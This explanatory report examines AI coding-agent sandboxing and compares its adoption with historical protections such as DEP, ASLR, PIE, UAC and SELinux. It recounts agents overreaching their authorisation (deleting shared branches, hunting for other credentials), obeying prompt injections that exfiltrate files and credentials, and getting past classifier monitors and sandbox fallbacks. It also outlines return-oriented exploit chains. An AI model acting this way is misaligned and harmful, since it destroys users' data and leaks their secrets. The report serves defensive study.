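# Will developers adopt containment for AI agents? Evidence from the spread of earlier security protections

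## AI agents, containment, and what counts as adoption

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Most agents that run on people's own computers write software. These coding agents, which include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, have millions of users. Containment limits what an agent can reach, even if the model misbehaves or the user isn't paying attention. The main way to contain an agent is to run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which an operating system or virtual machine confines the agent's commands. A sandboxed agent can still delete the wrong file, but only one inside the sandbox.

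As of December 2026, sandboxes for coding agents are available on every major desktop operating system. Some products turn the sandbox on by default, others leave that to the user, and many developers run agents with no containment. The history of earlier security protections offers some guide to how long it takes for an available protection to come into use. Comparing them with agent containment requires a single definition of "adoption", because the word can mean at least five different things.

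### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer opens a project folder and types that the invoice tests have been failing since this morning. This message goes to a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, which is the software around the model that runs the model's tool calls and applies limits to them. The harness sends the message to the model with a description of the available tools.

The model cannot run anything itself. It returns text, either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case the command `pytest tests/invoices`. The harness runs the command, adds the output (two failures, both in a rounding function) to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then requests to read the file with the rounding function, then an edit, then another test run. When it returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call, control goes back to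 the developer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex and notes that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Without a sandbox, each of those commands has the rights of the person who started the agent. Wiesen points out in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex can then do everything the user can do. The test run in the example could read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, or empty the documents folder, although fixing a rounding error requires neither. The test program may also start other programs, which have the same rights.

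### What can go wrong

Much of the recorded harm comes from ordinary mistakes by the agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 130 of them, the model's action did not match what the user wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but its command did not mark the tilde as a literal character. The tilde is also shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

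Overreach is harder to spot, because the agent has the right goal but goes past what the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Zhong and colleagues classify 50 of their reports as widened scope, including one in which an agent told to delete only its own files deleted all the project's code.

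In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a project file, and the agent follows them. Prompt injection accounts for only 21 of the 290 reports, but that count is a poor measure of its frequency because users are less likely to notice a copied password than a wiped disk. The reports in which the affected user never noticed the harm came from security researchers and typically involved theft of credentials.

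### What each safeguard can guarantee

A harness can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. The user can refuse any such action but may approve it without looking, and the prompt shows the command, not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a project. If an attacker has tampered with one of the project's dependencies, the same command also reads the user's SSH key and alters the shell's configuration, but the prompt looks the same as usual.

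The other weakness is users' attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the figure may understate how careful people are in real use, though users of the real product also approve nearly everything. The test environment less easily explains why refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

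Model-based checks use a second model to review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier examines the riskier actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive rationale cannot affect the decision, and the tool outputs, where injected text would appear. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and the rate was the same in long sessions as in short ones. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, although the testers had tuned those attacks against an older model.

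Still, a classifier can't guarantee that it will stop every dangerous action. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach by agents at Anthropic, the classifier let 17% through. Usually it had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constantly asking the user for permission, but doubts that any version could catch a malicious package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a second malicious package.

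A check on the user's intent is close to useless when an attacker tricks the user into giving the harmful instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that read like routine setup work but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing about the instruction looked out of place because it came from the user.

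Containment would have stopped that transfer, whether it resulted from error, overreach, prompt injection or a poisoned dependency, provided the sandbox had blocked access to either the credentials or the outside address. A filter that blocks the `rm` command doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file in other ways, such as with a line of Python, whereas a sandbox can block the deletion itself, whichever method the agent uses.

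A sandbox protects only against the actions it restricts. Codex's default sandbox restricts writing and network access but lets commands read almost any file, so only the network restriction keeps secrets from being sent out. Files in the project folder remain exposed because the agent must be able to edit them. Any permitted network address can also be used to send data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and an access key to a different Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account through the permitted address. Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It has since closed that route, but other permitted addresses raise the same problem.

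Developers can combine these safeguards, and containment makes the others less of a burden. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the sandbox and the approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox sets the boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. Most approval prompts are unnecessary inside a boundary, and Anthropic reported 84% fewer of them after it added a sandbox to Claude Code. Users can also get rid of the prompts by choosing full access mode, in which the agent runs commands with neither prompts nor a sandbox. Containment therefore competes with full access mode for users who mainly want the interruptions to end.

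### The isolation tools

Harness makers build sandboxes from existing operating system features, known as primitives. On macOS, they use Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile of permitted files and connections, and macOS enforces it on the command and everything the command starts.

Linux has several tools for restricting what a program can do. Bubblewrap starts a command with an empty view of the filesystem and adds only the folders that the harness lists. Its maintainers stress that it is a tool for building sandboxes, not a finished sandbox, so the protection depends entirely on the arguments it receives. Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program give up access to files and network ports. Any programs it then starts inherit the restrictions, and none of them can lift them. In *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) recommends that programs use whichever restrictions the running kernel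 offers and skip the rest, so the same harness can enforce less on a machine with an older kernel. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel.

A container packages a whole working environment, with the project folder attached, but normally shares the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel that starts fast enough to be used for a single agent session. It provides stronger separation than a container but takes more setup. *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (Thoughtworks, 2026) lists tools across this whole range and calls sandboxing "a sensible default rather than an optional enhancement".

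These options also differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file-editing tools or MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent more tools). Codex's sandbox also excludes MCP servers. A container or virtual machine can enclose the entire harness, including add-ons.

### Two groups of developers

"Developers" can mean people who use coding agents on their own machines or people who build agents for others. Builders range from engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI to a small firm that makes an agent for accountants. They decide whether a product has a sandbox, whether it is on by default, and what happens when a command fails inside it, and each decision reaches every new customer. Users decide individually whether to leave the sandbox on, often in the middle of other work.

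Builders also make different choices for different customers. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox with exceptions that the user can approve, reasoning that a programmer can read a shell command. Cowork runs its commands inside a virtual machine because most of its users cannot read them.

The most useful single measure of uptake is the contained share, the fraction of agents' commands on developers' own machines that run inside an enforced sandbox. It measures what happens on users' machines, but builders' decisions strongly affect it.

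### Five stages of adoption

| Stage | Condition | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | A platform offers a working isolation tool | Makers of operating systems and virtual machines |
| Supported | A product can run its commands inside that tool | Builders |
| On by default | A new user gets the sandbox without doing anything | Builders |
| In force | The sandbox confines the commands of real working sessions | Users, builders and the state of the machine |
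| Locked | The person at the keyboard cannot switch it off | Employers and builders |

The widest gap, and the easiest to overlook, is between turning a sandbox on and having it confine commands. If a user enables Claude Code's sandbox but lacks a required Linux package, Claude Code runs commands unconfined, according to Anthropic, unless another setting makes it exit. Some tools, such as Docker, do not work inside the sandbox, so users exempt them. Claude Code can also rerun a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, which is called fallback. The user normally has to approve the rerun. But if the user has already created a standing rule allowing a command such as `curl`, which transfers data over the network, that rule also covers reruns outside the sandbox, and Claude Code does not ask again.

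Locking is mostly a matter for organisations. OpenAI requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox through a managed configuration that omits full access from the permitted modes. Anthropic offers employers similar controls for Claude Code's built-in sandbox. A container definition that a team shares in its code repository is weaker. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* classes it as a convention, because nothing stops a developer from starting Claude Code outside the container.

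Two invented products show that the stages do not form a strict sequence. The first, Heron, ships with its sandbox on. Of its 100 users, 70 keep that setting and run 100 commands a day each, while the other 30 have switched to full access and run 300 each. Ten of the 70 lack the Linux package that the sandbox needs, so their sandbox never starts. For the remaining 60, one command in ten falls back to running outside the sandbox. Heron's users therefore run 16,000 commands a day, of which 5,400 stay inside a sandbox, a contained share of 34%.

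Wren ships with its sandbox off. It too has 100 users, who each run 100 commands a day. Of these users, 80 work for a bank that locks the sandbox on and forbids fallback, and the other 20 have left it off. Wren fails the on-by-default test but has a contained share of 80%.

When the two are pooled, the adoption rate depends on the unit counted. Half the products have the sandbox on by default, three quarters of the users have it switched on, and just over half of the commands run inside it. Published figures also mix these units. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used its no-prompt mode or told it to stop asking about shell commands, while 25% of interactive sessions began in no-prompt mode. Both numbers can be right, because the 62% includes anyone who did either thing even once.

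Counting commands is also flawed, because a harmless directory listing counts as much as a command that replaces a live database. Commands that run outside containment through fallback or a standing exception usually do so because they need access to something beyond the boundary, so they probably carry more than their proportional share of the risk.

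## Protections each program had to request: DEP and address randomization

A working protection can go unused for years when developers have to request it for each program. In the 2000s Microsoft added Data Execution Prevention (DEP) and address space layout randomization (ASLR) to Windows. Both are mitigations, which make software flaws harder to exploit without removing them. On desktop PCs, most programs from other companies got neither unless their developers requested it, and in 2010 half of a sample of popular programs used neither. Linux distributions, which package thousands of programs with an operating system, had similar protections and turned them on for whole collections of software at once. Windows and Linux are therefore a useful comparison for agent sandboxes.

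### How the attack works

Programs written in languages such as C often set aside a fixed block of memory, called a buffer, for incoming data. If a flawed program copies in more data than fits, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, often including the return address, which is the location where the processor continues when the current function finishes. An attacker can exploit the flaw with a document or web page that contains machine code and a new return address pointing to it. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the attacker's code, which runs with all the rights of the program.

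DEP blocks the last step. It lets a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both. The attacker's code arrives as data, which has to go into writable memory, so the code cannot run and the program crashes instead. Microsoft introduced DEP in 2004 with Windows XP Service Pack 2, the update that also turned on the Windows firewall by default.

Attackers got around DEP by reusing code that the program had already loaded. *The Danger of Unrandomized Code* (Schwartz, 2011) describes how an attacker picks out short instruction sequences, called gadgets, that each end in a return instruction, and overwrites the stack with a list of their addresses. Each gadget then passes control to the next. One gadget might load a number, another might load a memory address, and a third might write the number to that address. The chain can be short because it only has to call the system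 function that makes memory executable. Ordinary injected code then runs as it did before DEP.

ASLR, which arrived with Windows Vista in 2007, makes those addresses unpredictable by loading code and data at random locations. A wrong guess will probably crash the program. Without DEP, though, an attacker can fill much of a 32-bit program's memory with copies of the injected code and jump to a likely spot. Even with DEP, a small amount of code at a fixed address can be enough for an attack. Schwartz and two colleagues built a tool that searches for gadgets automatically. In 80% of programs of at least 20 KB, it could chain them to call any function the program already used, with arguments the attacker chose. Microsoft's guidance to software companies, *Windows ISV Software Security Defenses* by Howard, Miller and colleagues (2010), describes DEP and ASLR as "only effective when used together".

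### Requesting protection on Windows

Windows has four system-wide settings for DEP. "Always on" and "always off" allow no exceptions. "Opt-out" applies DEP to every program that does not disable it, and "opt-in" applies it only to programs that enable it. According to Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009), servers used opt-out by default, while XP and Vista used opt-in. Microsoft enrolled many of its own Windows programs through a compatibility database, which covered 305 processes on XP Service Pack 2.

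Other companies could make the request with the linker, the tool that joins compiled code into a finished program. Its `/NXCOMPAT` option added a mark to the file's header. Vista turned on DEP for any program with that mark, but XP ignored it. To get DEP on XP Service Pack 3, a program had to call `SetProcessDEPPolicy` as it started, so a company with customers on both systems needed both the option and the call. Michael Howard of Microsoft warned in *New NX APIs added to Windows Vista SP1, Windows XP SP3* that a program using both could get an "Access Denied" error even though nothing was wrong. The security firm Secunia concluded in 2010 that the extra call "proved confusing to almost all vendors" (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Secunia Survey of DEP and ASLR*).

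ASLR needed a second linker option, `/DYNAMICBASE`, on every file. DEP applies to a whole running program, but Windows randomizes the program and each of its libraries separately. A single library at a fixed address gives an attacker gadgets at known locations, even if every other file is randomized.

Adoption could be slow even in a large, security-conscious project like Firefox. According to Secunia findings reproduced in a comment below a Krebs on Security article, Firefox carried the DEP mark from June 2008, but Mozilla did not add the call for XP until July 2009. Version 3.6.3, which Secunia tested in 2010, still had ten libraries without randomization. All ten had the same preferred address, so the same library always loaded there.

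Attackers looked for such gaps. Microsoft's Office 2007 and 2010 included a library, HXDS.DLL, that lacked ASLR, and attackers used it in exploits for four flaws. A 2013 update fixed the library. Microsoft's *When ASLR makes the difference* (2014) reports that an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player, found in February 2014, still tried to use HXDS.DLL and would have failed there on an updated machine. The exploit also tried an old Java 6 library without ASLR, which Microsoft could not fix. The built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex leave a comparable gap because they don't cover MCP servers, so one unconfined server may be able to reach files that the agent's own commands cannot.

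Requesting the protections took little work, but finding out what they would break was more difficult. Howard and colleagues report that DEP did not reduce performance and that ASLR generally did not either. Stevens (2010), in *PDF, DEP, ASLR and Integrity Levels*, showed that anyone could switch on both in a finished program by editing its header.

### Why Microsoft did not force the change

Some legitimate programs break under DEP because they generate machine code while running. Older versions of Microsoft's Active Template Library, which many companies built into their products, did this. In opt-in mode Windows could work around the problem, but under "always on" the workaround was off and those programs could crash. Microsoft Office was also known to crash in that mode when opening documents with macros. ASLR instead broke programs that relied on code being at a fixed address.

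Even Internet Explorer 7, Microsoft's browser when Vista was released, ran without DEP. The security researchers Sotirov and Dowd noted in slides from 2008 that attackers didn't need to bypass a protection "that isn't there".

Microsoft could be stricter with 64-bit programs because there were few old ones to break. DEP is always on for them, and nobody can turn it off. Eric Lawrence, a Microsoft product manager, explains in *Defensive Technology* on his blog text/plain that a 64-bit version in those years proved that someone was still maintaining the program. But 64-bit programs still had to request the widest address randomization in Windows 8 because some of them cut memory addresses short, as Microsoft's *Software defense* explains. Coding agents are as new as 64-bit programs were then, but they run older compilers, package managers and containers.

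Administrators could use Microsoft's free Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit (EMET) to force mitigations onto a program without waiting for its maker, even if the maker had abandoned it. They then had to test every combination of program and mitigation themselves, because a forced mitigation could crash a program at startup or much later, in some rarely used feature. Microsoft ended support for EMET in 2018, and Windows now includes a replacement, Exploit Protection. Lawrence advises most people to leave its settings alone, reasoning that Microsoft would already have turned on any mitigation that was safe for every program.

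Windows 8 added a narrower override, Force ASLR, that lets an application require randomization of nearly every library it loads. Microsoft turned it on for Internet Explorer 10 and Office 2013 but not for applications in general, because it can break libraries and uses more memory. Force ASLR let the maker of an exposed program randomize plug-in libraries without waiting for each plug-in's developer.

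### What surveys found on Windows

Five counts between 2010 and 2015 give some idea of how far the protections spread. Dark Reading's *Popular Windows Apps Reject Microsoft Security Features* (2010) reported the first, by Secunia. Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP* quotes results from the second, which Microsoft published in March 2011. The third is in Cevik's master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications* (2012). The German laboratory AV-TEST reported the last two in *Self-Protection for Antivirus Software* (2014) and *Self-Protection in Windows Applications* (2015).

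| Date | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 16 popular non-Microsoft programs | Programs with neither DEP nor ASLR | 50% |
| March 2011 | 41 popular consumer programs | Programs with full DEP | 71% |
| March 2011 | The same 41 programs | Programs with full ASLR | 34% |
| September 2012 | 45 popular programs | Directly executable files with DEP | 65% |
| September 2012 | The same 45 programs | All inspected files with ASLR | 76% |
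| October 2014 | 32 security products | Share of each product's files with DEP and ASLR | About 5% to 100% |
| October 2015 | Just under 20 popular programs | Share of each program's files with DEP and ASLR | 0% to 100% |

These figures do not show whether ASLR use rose or fell, because Microsoft and Cevik surveyed different programs and counted different things. Microsoft found ASLR in 34% of programs, while Cevik found it in 76% of files. Only four of Cevik's 45 programs, or 9%, had ASLR on every file, so a count of fully protected programs would suggest a fall rather than a rise. File counts are also a weak measure because some files hold only data. The antivirus maker Sophos told AV-TEST that many of its unprotected files were of that kind.

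All the samples favoured well-known software. iTnews' *Third-party apps failing to use Windows security features* reported that Thomas Kristensen of Secunia feared adoption would be even worse among companies his firm had not examined, because large companies that often receive reports of flaws have the most reason to act. Microsoft's sample of 41 programs may also overstate adoption, because it included some of Microsoft's own, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks*.

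In Microsoft's survey, 46% of programs had ASLR on only some of their files, and 20% had it on none. The survey is more informative about differences between kinds of software. All the browsers had full ASLR, but only 30% of browser plug-ins did. Microsoft's report called adoption in most parts of the market "very slow" after four years. Jeff Jones, a Microsoft director, was more positive in Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP*, where he added full and partial use together to reach 80%. That figure overstates the protection, because a single library loaded at a fixed address can help an attacker bypass ASLR.

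Cevik also found that 34 of the 45 programs contained files from more than one company. A developer could set every option correctly and still ship another company's unprotected component. Several antivirus makers gave AV-TEST this explanation, and others said their own protective technology was incompatible with DEP and ASLR. Half of the consumer security suites had both protections on more than 90% of their files, but Trend Micro's business product had them on just under 19%.

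The 2015 test shows that a program could change quickly once its maker acted. Java went from no protected files in version 6 to full coverage in version 7. Coverage could also fall, as it did when Firefox went from 100% in one release to below 90% in the next. 7-Zip and GIMP, two widely used open source programs, still had no protected files more than eight years after Vista appeared.

### Linux distributions changed the default

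A Linux distribution builds most of its software from source code with its own compiler settings. In 2006 Ubuntu modified its compiler to apply several protections automatically. One was the stack protector, which places a random value next to the return address and stops the program if that value has changed. Debian, from which Ubuntu derives, declined to do the same and instead used settings in each package's build instructions. It had no good way to apply those settings to all packages until about 2012.

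Kees Cook, a developer who had urged Debian to follow Ubuntu, found in *compiler hardening in Ubuntu and Debian* (2014) that Ubuntu had built 91.5% of its archive with some of these protections, against 55.2% for Debian. Among the packages in a default installation, the figures were 99% and 74%. Ubuntu's choice also affected software outside its archive, since programs compiled on Ubuntu got the protections by default.

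Full address randomization took longer. Linux already randomized shared libraries, but it could move the main program only if the developer had built it as a position-independent executable (PIE). PIE made programs 5–10% slower on 32-bit PCs, so distributions at first used it only for sensitive packages. Fedora required PIE for many packages, but maintainers often did not follow the rules, according to Fedora's proposal *F22 System Wide Change*. Fedora then made PIE the default for all packages in version 23, released in 2015.

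Changing the default did not immediately bring full coverage. In July 2015, after Fedora had rebuilt its packages, the Fedora developer Adam Jackson found that 5,166 of 16,615 executables, or 31%, were still not PIEs. This was partly because some packages ignored the distribution's linker settings (Roy, 2015, *Investigation of the F23 mass rebuild*).

Ubuntu made PIE the default on 64-bit PCs in October 2016 and on every type of processor a year later, according to Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags*. Before adopting the change, Debian tested it on its whole archive in August 2016. Debian's *FTBFS with PIE & bindnow* (2016) records that 1,188 packages that otherwise built normally failed to build with PIE and a related protection. Developers wrote patches, and a follow-up on Debian's mailing list reported that many of those packages then built. The formal proposal, Debian's *Enabling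 PIE by default for Stretch* (2016), set a one-week deadline for major objections and allowed exceptions for individual packages and processor types. Debian 9, released in 2017, had PIE on by default.

Before the change, the setting `-pie` in a package's build instructions meant only that the package did not request PIE, but afterwards it switched PIE off. Bunk (2017), in *gdal shouldn't disable PIE*, found that a widely used mapping library had PIE disabled this way, probably by accident.

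By 2019 the change was largely over. Cook reported in *package hardening asymptote* (2019) that his Ubuntu measurements had stopped working in January and that nobody, including him, noticed until June, because the short-term graphs had been flat for years. *Millions of Binaries Later* (Petsios, 2019) still found incomplete coverage across five distributions, but its sample included Ubuntu 12.04 and 14.04, which predate the switch to PIE.

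### Why Linux moved further

A few people at each distribution could set the default, rebuild the software and repair what broke. On Windows, thousands of companies each had to learn about the options, test them and release a new version. A company that switched on DEP also risked blame for any resulting crashes. Kristensen told Dark Reading that some developers avoided DEP because it can crash buggy programs, and they preferred stability to security.

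Access to source code does not explain why Ubuntu was 36 percentage points ahead of Debian in 2014, since both had it. They also shared much of the same software, and Cook measured them with the same method. Access is a plausible rival explanation for the difference between Windows and Linux, because Microsoft could not rebuild other companies' programs, but publishing source code did not protect the Windows versions of 7-Zip and GIMP. Debian did need source code to fix its failing packages.

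Microsoft could also protect outside companies' programs without editing their code, by changing the defaults in its own compiler and linker. In Cevik's thesis, two protections that those tools had turned on by default since 2003 covered 93% and 91% of the relevant files, well above the figures for DEP and ASLR. One of the two was a stack check much like Ubuntu's. Part of that gap exists because outside companies had had four more years to adopt the older protections. DEP and ASLR became linker defaults only with Visual Studio 2010, according to TechTarget's *Why it's important to turn on DEP and ASLR Windows security features*. A new default reaches programs only as companies upgrade their tools and release new builds. Two years after the 2010 version came out, it had produced only 29% of the files that Cevik could trace to a Microsoft linker.

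Slower performance explains some of the timing on Linux but little of the delay on Windows, where the protections barely slowed programs. Exposure to attack probably mattered more. Browser makers adopted ASLR early, and Microsoft attributed this to the amount of untrusted data that browsers handle. Yet security products also handle hostile files, and only 20% of those in Microsoft's survey fully used ASLR.

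Distributors could also be slow to decide, although their central control made adoption fast once they did. PIE caused no comparable slowdown on 64-bit PCs when Schwartz wrote in 2011, and Cook argued in 2014 that it should probably be the default there, but Ubuntu didn't make it the default until late 2016.

A few companies make the most popular harnesses for coding agents, so the decision is nearly as concentrated as it was on Linux. Those companies can turn on a sandbox for every new user in a single release. But they cannot rebuild Docker or a customer's build scripts to work inside it, so, like Microsoft, they must choose between breaking other people's software and allowing exceptions.

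## Protections that were on by default, and who switched them off

A company that turns a protection on for everyone will break some programs and annoy some users. Whether the default lasts depends on what those users do next and how the company responds. Microsoft faced this with a firewall in 2004, the permission prompts of Windows Vista in 2007 and a block on Office macros in 2022. The Fedora project, and later Google, faced it with SELinux, which confines programs on Linux. All four protections survive, but their developers first narrowed, softened or temporarily withdrew every one except the firewall.

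### The Windows XP firewall

Windows XP had a firewall from its release in 2001 that blocked incoming network traffic the computer had not requested, but it was off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread between PCs through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. A PC could be infected without any mistake by its user other than not installing the patch. Microsoft pointed out that PCs running the firewall were safe from the worm. Seltzer (2004), in *Dont Toss That Personal Firewall*, objected that this missed the point, because the firewall was off by default and interfered with ordinary networking.

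Within days of the Blaster outbreak, Microsoft decided to turn the firewall on by default in new copies of Windows XP, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003). A year later, Service Pack 2 (SP2) brought existing PCs an improved firewall that was on "in almost all configurations", according to the US government alert *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (CISA, 2004).

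Microsoft had waited because such a firewall breaks some applications, which eWeek's *Windows XP SP2s Firewall Will Be in Your Face* says the company always worked hard to avoid. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explained that people often ignored security features for fear that "something might break", so the company was switching many of them on.

SP2 did break some software. Virus Bulletin (2004) noted that several antivirus and firewall products lost functions, although their makers had had months to test the update. *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to SP2 (Andersen and Abella, 2004) lists fifteen management consoles that could fail to connect to another PC because the firewall blocked the port they used. Error messages such as "The network path was not found" did not indicate the cause. A one-line command fixed the problem by opening that port and leaving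 the rest of the firewall in place. Anyone with administrator rights could also turn the whole firewall off.

Infections were much rarer on updated PCs. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that Microsoft's malware removal tool found 79% of its Blaster infections on the original XP, 21% on Service Pack 1 and almost none on SP2. For malware in general, SP2 accounted for 3% of removals and the two older versions of XP for 63%, after Microsoft adjusted for how often the tool ran on each version, according to CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows*. The firewall can explain only part of the difference. SP2 also closed the hole that Blaster used and tightened Internet Explorer, and Microsoft acknowledged that people who had not installed it were probably easier to infect anyway. These figures also don't measure how many people left the firewall on.

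### User Account Control

About 75% of Windows PCs had a single account with full administrator rights, according to *User Account Control*, an article by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows. Any program the user started had those rights too. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) gave these users ordinary rights for most work and asked for approval when a program needed more. The prompt appeared on a separate, protected screen so that malware could not imitate it.

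In Windows Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one User Account Control (UAC) prompt. The magazine Maximum PC claimed that most users turned UAC off "after mere moments". Microsoft checked this claim against data from 9 million sessions in late 2007. Its *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reports that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. UAC may have stayed on partly because the off switch was hard to find, as Fathi concedes.

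Many people who left UAC on gained little from it. Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% after its first service pack. This does not prove they were careless, since many prompts concerned something the user had just asked for. But in a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Microsoft worried that people were approving prompts out of habit, as developers now do with prompts from agents.

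Frequent prompts also put pressure on the companies whose programs caused them. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) reports that David Cross, who had worked on UAC, said Microsoft had built it "to annoy users". Cross explained that the company needed "a heavy hammer" to get software makers to stop requiring administrator rights.

The pressure on software companies seems to have worked. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 in the early months to 168,149 in August 2008, and the share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50% to 33%. Fathi notes that prompts also become rarer as a PC ages, because people install less software. But Windows' own components also rose from 17 to 29 of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts, which ageing does not easily explain. Fathi attributes this rise to other companies having fixed their programs. Those companies had a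 reason to act because customers saw a UAC prompt every time a badly written program asked for rights it did not need. That reason was missing for DEP and ASLR. Customers could not see, for example, that a program lacked address randomization.

Windows 7 let users choose among four levels of prompting, and at the default level it no longer prompted them for approval when they changed Windows settings (Microsoft, *User Account Control (UAC)*). Microsoft had compared the old and new behaviour on users of a test release, giving each to half of them. DeVaan, in *Update on UAC*, reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. More than two prompts appeared in about 15% of sessions under the old setting and 4% under the new one. The two groups had similar rates of malware infection, but DeVaan does not say how large they were, and a small trial could easily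 miss a difference in such a rare event.

The softer default in the Windows 7 beta let a program switch UAC off without the user seeing a prompt. Microsoft first replied that malware would already have to be running to do this, and that UAC was "not a security boundary". After many complaints, Microsoft reversed its position and announced in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that any change to the UAC level would require approval. An agent's sandbox has the same weakness if the agent can edit the sandbox's settings file.

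### SELinux on Fedora, servers and phones

Ordinary Linux permissions depend mainly on which user is running a program. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) first developed, adds a second check by labeling programs and files and allowing a program to access a file only if a policy permits that combination of labels. With a suitable policy, an attacker who takes over a web server can read its web pages but not the mail stored on the same machine.

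Fedora first tried a "strict" SELinux policy that covered the whole system. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, recalls that a high percentage of Fedora's own developers turned SELinux off in a test release of Fedora Core 2. Walsh (2004), in *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, writes that the team found hundreds of problems in the policy, and that SELinux clashed with the system whenever users customised their machines in unexpected ways. The final release of Core 2 shipped with SELinux off by default, according to eWeek's *Fedora Core 3 Tries Out Latest SELinux*.

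For Fedora Core 3, later in 2004, Walsh's team at Red Hat wrote a "targeted" policy that confined only a few background services, such as the web server. Fedora turned this policy on by default, though Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* notes that users could decline it during installation or disable it later. According to Sundaram's *SElinux* (2006), the policy covered about a dozen services in Core 3 and 91 in Core 4. Red Hat also turned SELinux on by default in version 4 of its commercial system, which many companies used for servers.

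Servers remained difficult because administrators set them up in ways that the policy's writers could not foresee. Suppose an administrator moves a website's files from a home directory to the web server's folder. The files keep their old SELinux label, so the server cannot read them, even though their ordinary permissions are correct. Relabelling the folder takes one command, but the administrator has to know that the label is the problem. The command `setenforce 0` also gets the website working, because it stops SELinux from blocking anything on the machine. Forum answers and installation guides for server software commonly advised people to disable SELinux, and Red Hat engineers campaigned against this. There is no good count of how many administrators followed the advice.

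Android, by contrast, made SELinux mandatory in stages. In 2013 Google added it to Android 4.3 in a mode that only logged violations, then enforced it for a few core services in version 4.4. Android 5.0 enforced it for the whole system in 2014, and Google required phone makers to ship it that way. An owner cannot turn it off without first defeating the phone's other protections.

Google could be this strict because phone makers assemble and test all the system software before they sell a phone. Their engineers find the policy's mistakes and can fix them. The owner adds only apps, which Android already confined separately. A developer's laptop is more like a server than a phone, because its owner keeps installing tools and changing how they work together.

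### The Office macro block

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Attackers had long emailed documents containing malicious macros, with a message urging the recipient to enable them. Office already required the user's permission to run macros, but Check Point Research's *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What It Means* (2022) points out that a single click was enough to give it.

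In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for enabling macros in Office files from the internet. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive through a browser or as email attachments. Under the new default, Office blocks macros in a marked file and shows only a link to an explanation. To run the macro, the user has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock".

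The block reached users of Office's preview version in April. Microsoft withdrew it in July after complaints from some clients, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. Security experts then criticised the withdrawal. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), by an Office developer who thought the policy sound, describes Office users' reaction as "collective rage". Microsoft said the withdrawal was temporary and that it was "fully committed" to the change.

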